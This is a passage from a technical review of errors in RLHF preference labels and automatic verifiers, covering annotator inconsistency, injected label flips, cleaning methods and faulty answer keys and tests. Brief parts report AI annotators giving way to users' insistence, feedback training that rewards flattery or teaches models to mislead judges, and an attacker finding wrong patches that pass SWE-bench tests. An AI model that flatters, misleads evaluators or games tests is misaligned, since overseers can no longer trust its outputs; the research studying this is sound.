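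Unstable labels also limit how accurate any reward model can appear. The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them, about the same rate at which the returning participants' second answers matched their first. If 15% of strong labels are random errors, a model that predicted everyone's stable preferences perfectly would still match only about 85% of the labels.

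If annotators repeat their own choices only about 70% of the time, as in the retest, two people with identical tastes would agree no more often than that. The 70% agreement that Yan and colleagues found could therefore arise without any difference in taste, though the two studies used different tasks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for unplanned repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same annotator had scored two items with near-identical prompts. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of an annotator's shifts in score.

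This 20% is an uncertain estimate of inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical replies, so the annotator may have noticed a real difference in the other 71. The paper's averages are also hard to reconcile. It gives a mean difference of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs, but four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points. The remaining fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, whereas the exact repeats among them average 35. The paper also puts the median annotator's rate of inconsistency at 56%. That and the overall 20% could both be right if a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

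Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same and sorted them into four types.

| Type of response | What it means | Diagnostic | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers because the task requires it | The same item gets a very different answer later | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
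| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A new wording with the same meaning changes the answer | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread something or misunderstood the task, or the form was faulty | The order of the replies changes the answer, or an obvious failure gets a good score | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
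| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Answers hold steady over time and across wordings, and predict behaviour | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded everyone who had answered consistently. Finding only one genuine preference among these cases therefore doesn't mean that such preferences are rare.

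The sorting also depended heavily on the authors' own judgement. PRISM has repeated items but no reworded versions of them, so they could not apply the diagnostic for constructed preferences there. Instead, they asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 inconsistencies on subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this pattern as support for the categories, but it partly follows from their rule. Inconsistent scores for the same greeting might have another cause, such as the annotator comparing it with different alternatives each time. To study reworded items, they used a second dataset, which contains harm ratings, and found large swings there too.

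The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. The idea of constructed preferences comes from psychology experiments in which people sometimes chose option A over option B but gave B the higher rating.

Bansal and colleagues found something similar when they collected ratings of single language model replies and, separately, direct comparisons of the same replies. The two methods implied different verdicts in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because two replies that both score 6 out of 7 count as a tie even if one wins the comparison. The replies on which the methods disagreed were also close in perceived quality. But in some cases annotators gave more weight to how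 much information a reply contained when rating it and to accuracy when comparing it with another, so the verdict depended partly on the form of the question.

Retests don't detect annotators who consistently interpret a criterion differently from how the developer meant it. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could give the same labels on every retest, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or testing whether particular groups respond to an item in unexpected ways.

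### Swapped choices

Wu's experiment gives grounds for caution in using annotators' written explanations to interpret their labels. Fifty people, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of replies. After half of their choices, they had to explain the decision on a page that showed only one reply, labelled as the one they had selected. On four trials per person, it was the reply they had rejected.

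Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant chose a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps.

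The explanations were less confused than the 91% suggests. In 69 trials the explanation still described the reply the participant had originally chosen, while in 42 it drew on the swapped reply. Another 71 were too vague to trace to either. Language models first coded the explanations, and Wu then checked by hand which reply each one drew on.

Participants had already made their choices before the swap and nobody asked them to choose again, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. It suggests that asking annotators to confirm a stored choice would miss many recording mistakes, at least when the page shows only one reply. Many professional labelling tools keep both replies in view, which should make a swap easier to spot.

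Wu also tested fifteen AI annotators, all released in 2025 or earlier. Each model chose between two replies in each of 200 pairs, and Wu then sent a message calmly thanking it for choosing the other reply. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models' original answers were still in the conversation, so they could have used them to correct the message. When Wu had the models first choose without giving reasons, four accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

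In another version, the follow-up message described the model's choice correctly but insisted that the other reply was much better. A coding error affected this test for two models, and the other thirteen gave way at a median rate of 91%. This shows that an AI annotator's verdict can change when somebody expresses an opinion, even if the replies stay the same. It doesn't measure the accuracy of AI labels, because an ordinary labelling run has no follow-up messages.

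### Errors that annotators share

Repeat tests and agreement rates both miss a mistake that most annotators make every time, so finding it requires an independent check of the replies. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used such a check to study confident tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors they saw, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 replies for each type of error.

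The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in replies that sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in replies that sounded unsure than in ordinary replies, although the authors found fewer. The unsure replies were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Standard quality checks might not have caught this problem. More than 97% of the time, annotators in an earlier round of the same study gave lower ratings to replies that belonged to a different prompt, so they were paying attention. They also agreed fairly well about which replies contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But they rated the misplaced replies as less factual too, even though the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false, apparently because a poor overall impression influenced their judgement of the facts.

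Some kinds of error also lowered overall quality scores more than others. Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators mark errors and another rate overall quality from 1 to 5, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request lowered it much less. In the later round, ratings of confidence and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, because good replies may also sound confident.

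A reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward confident wording, just as it can learn to reward length. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. The finding about missed errors is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied the tone, but it relies on their own fact-checking and on models from 2023.

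The evidence on length is less consistent. Bansal and colleagues found no notable difference in length between preferred and rejected replies, but their model could write at most 128 tokens, so annotators never saw a very long reply. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found an overall preference for longer replies, yet in their own data verbosity was the most common source of disagreement. If half of annotators prefer long replies and half prefer short ones, length explains many disagreements but gives neither kind of reply an overall advantage.

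Annotators may also reward replies that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that optimising for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for such flattery. This is harder to detect when annotators can't check the answer. In another study cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's chatty, wordy style. Wu cites a paper by Wen and colleagues on how training with such feedback can teach a model to mislead its human judges.

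A paid annotator may also have a language model make the comparison, so that a label sold as human contains the model's errors. Wu disabled copying and pasting and screened for automated participants, which blocks the easiest ways to do this. An annotator could still photograph the screen, and a choice between two replies includes no writing to check for signs of a model.

### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

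Developers commonly settle disagreement by majority vote or by dropping contested pairs. Voting works well if annotators share a preference and make independent mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If each annotator is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of five about 6%.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate differences between annotators as an end in itself (the German *Selbstzweck* of the title), even when this doesn't improve a model's performance. They call these differences "human label variation" and distinguish them from errors such as misclicks. They recommend publishing every annotator's label and recruiting annotators who reflect the population the model will serve. Where a system has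 to reach a single decision, they suggest recording dissent, as courts do when judges disagree.

Majority voting can erase a real division of opinion. If 60% of people firmly prefer a short reply and 40% a long one, a large panel will nearly always vote for the short reply, and the stored label will look the same as if everyone had preferred it. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels favoured one reply about as decisively on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label did not solve this. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply was better at identifying the pairs that divide people.

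People seem to want different things from chatbots. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. When the researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, the models' answers covered only 41% of the range of human preferences.

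Some of that variation could still be noise. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which perhaps seven concerned any one pair of opposing values. People who picked at random would also get different average scores, clustered around the middle like the participants' scores. A stronger test would compare each person's choices on half of the prompts with their choices on the other half. The dataset the researchers later released allows further checks, because it contains 233,319 comparisons with many conversations per annotator, and at least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of its prompts.

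Ghafouri and colleagues raise this objection to efforts to represent diverse preferences, arguing that developers should first establish whether a label expresses a preference at all. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the answer to the greeting don't reflect a minority view that needs protecting. They also argue that inattention doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

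The two positions overlap. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank want developers to reduce errors through better annotator training, instructions and interfaces, but they acknowledge that errors are difficult to tell from real variation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers should preserve genuine differences, and that even an unstable choice can be informative. For example, someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use. The two groups mainly disagree about labels whose cause nobody knows. These include most existing data, because the major public datasets store one label per pair.

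It makes sense to remove disagreement when a fact can settle it. In the login example, an annotator who overlooks the logging line has made a mistake, and counting votes would be the wrong way to resolve it. Disagreement is worth keeping when people understand the task the same way and stand by their choices. Filtering out inconsistent annotators can remove a point of view along with the noise. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient.

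Showing each annotator a small share of pairs twice would be a cheap way to start separating these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving less weight to annotators who often contradict themselves, but they say it is still unclear whether this produces better reward models. If two annotators make opposite choices and each repeats that choice when shown the pair again, neither label is necessarily wrong, and the developer has to choose a default or train the model to follow each user's stated preference.

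## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in an existing dataset are wrong, so researchers add errors of their own. They reverse a known share of the preference labels, train a reward model on the result and test it on labels they left unchanged. Repeating this at several rates gives a dose-response curve, which shows how the damage grows with the share of reversed labels.

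Researchers usually flip the labels of randomly chosen pairs. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), this standard protocol represents annotation that is "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips imitate misclicks reasonably well but differences of opinion poorly.

Other experiments replace labels with coin tosses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses coin tosses to model an annotator who sometimes picks a reply without reading. A toss matches the original label half the time, so replacing 50% of two-way labels has the same effect as flipping 25%.

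### How much corruption reward models tolerate

Early results suggested that reward models tolerate noisy labels fairly well. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, measured as the share of test pairs in which they scored the preferred reply higher.

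These percentages overstate how well the models held up, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it ends at 55%, losing three-quarters of its lead over guessing. The lowest percentage came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar decline in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced by random ones, 75.7% with half replaced, and 53.2% with all replaced.

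Wu measured accuracy and the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies. The experiment used all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and two networks, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and repeated each run with several random seeds. The average gap halved at 16.3% corruption in the smaller model and at 32.6% in the larger one. Accuracy in the smaller model fell by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, but by 17.4 at 50%, which left it at about chance.

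The larger model's tolerance may partly reflect how Wu trained or measured it. If a reward model fits its labels perfectly, randomly flipping a fraction e of them shrinks every gap to at most 1 − 2e of its original size, so the average gap should halve by 25% corruption. Wu trained each model for one pass through the data and estimated the halving points from a curve fitted to only five noise levels.

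The damage also depends on which labels are flipped. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps in one test and the 30% with the largest in another. Flipping the close pairs nearly eliminated the signal in both networks, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. In the smaller network, flipping the close pairs reversed 40% of the choices the uncorrupted model made, compared with 23% for the clear pairs and 20% for random flips at the same rate.

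This matters because annotators are probably least reliable on close pairs. But the result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, where a wrong label on a clear pair contradicts the scores more strongly than one on a close pair and so pushes them further in the wrong direction. The result needs to be replicated on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

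Accuracy depends only on which of two replies scores higher. Random flips shrink the gap between two scores but leave the same reply ahead, so the pair still counts as correct. With unlimited labels, random flips would therefore not lower accuracy until they reached 50%. Shen and colleagues saw the gap shrink as they flipped more labels, with their models' predicted probabilities moving towards 50%.

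Real datasets are limited, so every score contains some estimation error. Once the gaps between scores shrink, that error more often reverses the order of two replies, starting with the closest pairs. But the uncorrupted model was often wrong on close pairs too, so many of the reversals correct a mistake. Wu's figures for the smaller network show how far the new mistakes and the corrections cancel out. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and "right" means the model agreed with the test label.

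| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Choices that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 31% | 13% |

At 10% corruption, the model's predictions changed on one pair in nine, while its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs.

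Errors in the test labels also make a fall in accuracy look a little smaller. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a true fall of 10 points shows up as a fall of 7.

The scores also depended more on length as more labels were flipped. In the smaller network, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, the labels contained no information about quality or length, yet the network still tended to rank longer replies higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The gaps between its scores were tiny, but GRPO would enlarge them when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so a model trained on these scores could learn to write longer replies.

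Wu then tested how corruption affects the selection of replies. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 replies, a corrupted reward model scored them, and the uncorrupted reward model graded the one with the highest score. With the original labels, choosing the best of 64 raised the grade by 0.335 over a random choice. This gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% it was practically zero.

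Every corrupted model still gave its picks higher scores as the number of replies grew, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. The scores would rise even if they were random, because the highest of 64 draws is nearly always above the highest of two. For normally distributed scores, the best of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

The uncorrupted model is an imperfect grader because it learned from HH-RLHF's original labels, including their errors. Selecting among finished replies is also a weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning, which can train a model to produce replies that exploit flaws in the scores.

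Statistical tests comparing several corrupted models with several clean ones detected the corruption even at 10%, but a developer with only one dataset has no clean model for comparison. Wu mentions a real case involving UltraFeedback, a public dataset of replies rated by GPT-4. Correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

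### Remedies tested on injected flips

Pan and colleagues compared their own method with more than a dozen others under the same injected noise. They turned ratings of single replies into good-or-bad labels, flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. They then used each method to train a small network on features taken from an existing reward model.

Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another with the lowest total penalty. Their method matches labelled replies with the model's predictions for replies of similar meaning. The penalty for a match is higher if the replies are less alike or if the prediction is further from the label. The method only has to match a set share of the data, equal to 100% minus an estimated noise rate. It therefore leaves out the items with the highest penalties, which are often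 replies whose labels contradict those of similar replies.

The table gives the mean squared error on the test labels for some of the methods, where lower is better. Loss correction adjusts the training loss for an estimated flip rate, much as robust DPO does for preference pairs. Co-Teaching filters out items that are hard for the model to fit. Label smoothing changes how extreme the model's targets are, usually by moving them away from 0 or 1.

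| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss correction (F-correction) | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Filtering (Co-Teaching) | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Label smoothing (NLS) | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Best earlier method (ILDE) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Optimal transport | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Optimal transport reduced the error by 11% to 36% compared with no correction, but it was only slightly better than the best earlier method. Much of the remaining error probably does not come from the flipped labels, because the method still had an error of 0.056 on HelpSteer when only 5% of labels were flipped.

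The benefit shrank further after reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 20 steps with each reward model and had a judge model assess the replies to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, optimal transport raised the share of safe replies from 72.7% to 74.5%. With 2,000 test prompts, chance could explain a difference of that size. On a test of toxic requests, the share rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

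Corrections designed for preference pairs also have limits. *CompassDPO* (2026) compared several on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, with up to 30% of the training labels flipped at random. Conservative DPO (a form of label smoothing) and robust DPO both slowed the decline in performance, but it still fell noticeably at the higher rates. The best results came from the paper's own method, which weakens updates that conflict with the model's current ranking and limits the influence of extreme pairs.

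Xu and colleagues flipped preference labels with a probability that depended on the pair. Ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly as flips increased, while their method remained robust and estimated visibly higher flip rates for flipped pairs than for untouched ones. However, the injected errors were related to reply length, which is one of the features the method uses to detect them. Human errors may depend on features the method doesn't include.

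### Remedies tested on labels that people gave

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods for cleaning existing preference data. The methods use judge models, reward models or simple rules to identify suspect pairs, then remove those pairs or reverse their labels.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used a committee of eight existing reward models to clean HH-RLHF. They reversed a label if all eight disagreed with it. From the harmlessness data, they also removed pairs on which only one to three of the eight agreed with the label, because both replies were often bad. They kept the other contested pairs to preserve differences in taste.

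They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and on the original data, and had GPT-4o compare the results on 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time, give or take about eight points. That figure includes ties, which even two identical models would produce. Accuracy also rose from 72% to 83%, but the two models were tested on different sets, and the second set had been cleaned the same way as the training data.

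Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, weighted labels by annotator reliability instead. They used the natural disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their method first guesses the true preference for every pair. It then uses these guesses to estimate how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. It uses those rates to improve the guesses and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

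The method drops pairs whose most probable answer is a tie and weights the rest by the strength of agreement among reliable annotators. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of about 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50, so contested pairs still count for a good deal. Dropping pairs changes the data more than weighting them does. In MultiPref, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12% under simple aggregation.

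For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. Both benchmarks compare a model's replies with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. Removing the pairs on which annotators were least confident produced smaller gains, to 36.1% and 45.2%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8%, almost the same as with plain DPO, so the estimates seem to matter more than the weights.

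The benefit of reliability weighting varied across training methods and models. It was largest with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen starting model. Ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With reliability weighting, the win rate after training was 26.1%, still below its starting point. In a few other comparisons, including Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on MultiPref, the weighted version scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard than the ordinary one.

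The method defines "reliability" as how well an annotator matches an inferred consensus, so someone with a firm minority taste gets a low score even if she repeats every choice on a retest. The HelpSteer2 scores don't describe individuals, because the dataset has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues instead treated all first-listed ratings as one annotator's work, all second-listed ratings as another's, and so on.

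### Estimates of the noise already in public datasets

Several of these remedies need an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues estimated this with Cleanlab, which flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of Reddit replies. It flagged only 1.4% to 6.1% in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

The difference may come more from the format of the data than from how carefully people labeled it. Cleanlab compares each label with a trained model's prediction. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, which suggests that they checked each reply separately as "preferred" or "rejected". Those labels are hard to predict without seeing the alternative, because a good reply loses if the other one is better. A model that could not predict them at all would disagree with about half of them. HelpSteer's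 labels rate single replies, so they suit this kind of check much better.

A low flag rate doesn't mean that annotators agree, either. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, but annotators for its successor, HelpSteer2, disagreed on 24% of pairs.

Estimates also vary widely within HH-RLHF. The last column gives 1/(1 − 2e), the factor by which robust DPO would scale up its correction if the estimate e were the true flip rate.

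| Basis of the estimate | Suspect labels in HH-RLHF | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| All eight of Yeh and colleagues' reward models disagree with the label | 7% | 1.2 |
| Wu's estimate, based on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators | 10–15% | 1.3–1.4 |
| At most three of the eight reward models agree with the label | 26% | 2.1 |
| Cleanlab flags the sample | 39% | 4.5 |

Wu's estimate also depends on an assumption about why people disagree. If researchers and annotators made independent errors at the same rate and never differed in taste, 63% agreement would imply that about 24% of labels were wrong. For robust DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends assuming a flip rate of 5% to 20%, which excludes the two highest estimates.

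Yeh and colleagues grouped pairs by how many of eight reward models agreed with the label, then had three people recheck 40 pairs from each group. Some labels were plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the reply labeled as better suggested talking to the dog and asking what it needed, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys. All eight models disagreed with that label. Among the pairs where all eight models and most of the recheckers disagreed with the label, 64% were clear mistakes. The rest involved differences in taste or two bad replies.

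In another flagged pair, a user asked which dog breed is the smallest. One reply said it didn't know, and the other asked whether the user had a specific type in mind. Neither answered the question, so there was no correct label to restore. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators mark both replies as bad so developers can drop such pairs.

### What injected noise leaves out

Experimenters know the cause and rate of the errors they inject, whereas human errors are more frequent on some pairs than on others. In the three-day retest described earlier, people changed slight preferences more often than strong ones. Flipping every label with the same probability doesn't reproduce this pattern, and it doesn't create a false preference for any feature of a reply.

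*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduced a length bias by flipping labels so that shorter replies seemed better. It tested a method that gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change in the model could reverse. The researchers knew which labels they had changed, so they could test against the originals. If annotators themselves favour long replies, the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, and a reward model that corrects it will lose accuracy on them.

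The original labels already contain errors. If 15% of them are wrong and a researcher flips 10% of all labels at random, the error rate rises to 22% instead of 25%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. Dose-response curves therefore show the effect of adding errors to an unknown starting level.

Human labels can match a programmed reward less often than random labels would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences with the programmed reward in two datasets from a simulated robot hand. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. The researchers tried to reproduce the effect by randomly flipping labels in a different simulation, where every method got worse as the flip rate approached 50%. But even a 50% flip rate only removes the signal, so it does not reproduce labels that contradict the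 reward more often than they match it. People may have consistently misjudged the movements, or they may have valued something that the programmed reward did not measure.

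## Errors in answer keys, tests and automatic checkers

Verifiers depend on reference answers, tests, and rules for deciding whether two answers match. People write all three, and audits have found mistakes in each.

### Wrong reference answers

Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, were wrong. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, where annotators judged individual steps of maths solutions, were wrong. In a sample of Text2SQL tasks, which pair a plain-English question with a database query, 62% of the annotations were wrong.

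Wrong keys do more harm when they contain mistakes the model tends to make, so these shares don't directly measure the damage to training. If the model never gives the key's wrong answer, every attempt fails and the problem drops out of training. Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, tested the more harmful case by using a model's own wrong answers as keys. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were of this kind and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

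A recheck in the same work showed that 16.4% of the model answers first classed as wrong were right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. Without this recheck, an experiment reported as using 100% wrong keys would have used about 84%.

### Rules that reject correct answers

A maths checker extracts the final answer from a reply and tests whether it equals the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels almost perfectly matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

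On the maths datasets, at least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were right, a measure called precision. Recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
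| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The VERL checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can parse mathematical notation. Even so, a rule-based checker rejected "45°" when the answer key was π/4, although the question asked for an angle. Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems whose answers the rules handle badly. A checker that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers later.

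Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is compatible with the previous result, though it sounds much worse, because it is a share of rejected responses, while recall is a share of correct ones. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and the checker's recall is 0.86, the checker rejects 112 right answers along with all 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

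A checker's precision also depends on how often the model is right. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones has a precision of 99.7% when the model is right 80% of the time, but only 83% on problems that the model gets right 5% of the time.

Many rejections of correct answers come from how the checker is configured. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the answers.

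### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because the people who write them can only test the cases they think of. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell, with the largest drops between 19% and 29% depending on how many attempts counted. In MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests had also rejected correct programs.

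Tests for larger programs also have gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software projects. An automated attacker that could revise its attempts found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. With a single try, it succeeded on 18.4%. These are evaluation tasks, and the attacker was searching for gaps, so the figures don't show how often a model in training would find one. The attacker also succeeded on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, which developers use for training.

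Adding more tests can instead cause a checker to reject correct solutions. In the same audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

Errors can also enter formal proof tasks when a person or a model translates the original problem into a formal statement. The Lean proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes that statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true, and others could not be proved.

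### Training with random checking errors

Lv and colleagues, whose figures Gupta and Joshi report, reversed the reward on a share of the questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. With 40% of questions reversed, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with 30% reversed, although the theory of random errors predicted only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4).

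The reward may explain less of Qwen's improvement than it seems to. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama could do so for only 3.8%, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 fail to transfer to Llama or OLMo, another family of open models.

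*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that prior exposure can't be the whole explanation. Its experiments linked tolerance of bad rewards to a model's existing ability at the task. Qwen and Llama both improved with random rewards on some logic tasks that suited them, but neither did on harder ones. Under either explanation, the 72.0% is weak evidence that a model could learn something new from rewards this noisy.

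How the errors are spread also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, reports runs on programming tasks with injected errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight attempts in a group are correct and the checker reverses every verdict, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage is zero. If it reverses only one verdict, the correct attempt it marked wrong gets an advantage of −2.65. If each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being reversed, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one reversed verdict.

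Further runs varied the two error rates separately. The best score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, 0.878 with those rates swapped, and 0.781 with both at 50%. The paper cautions against concluding that either kind of error is worse, since individual runs vary and swapping the rates can also change the verifier's accuracy. With both rates at 50%, J is zero, so the 0.781 must come from something other than the verdicts, such as the model's starting ability. Rad and colleagues did find a difference on code. With J at 0.3 in both cases, the final score was 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

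### Errors a model can learn to trigger

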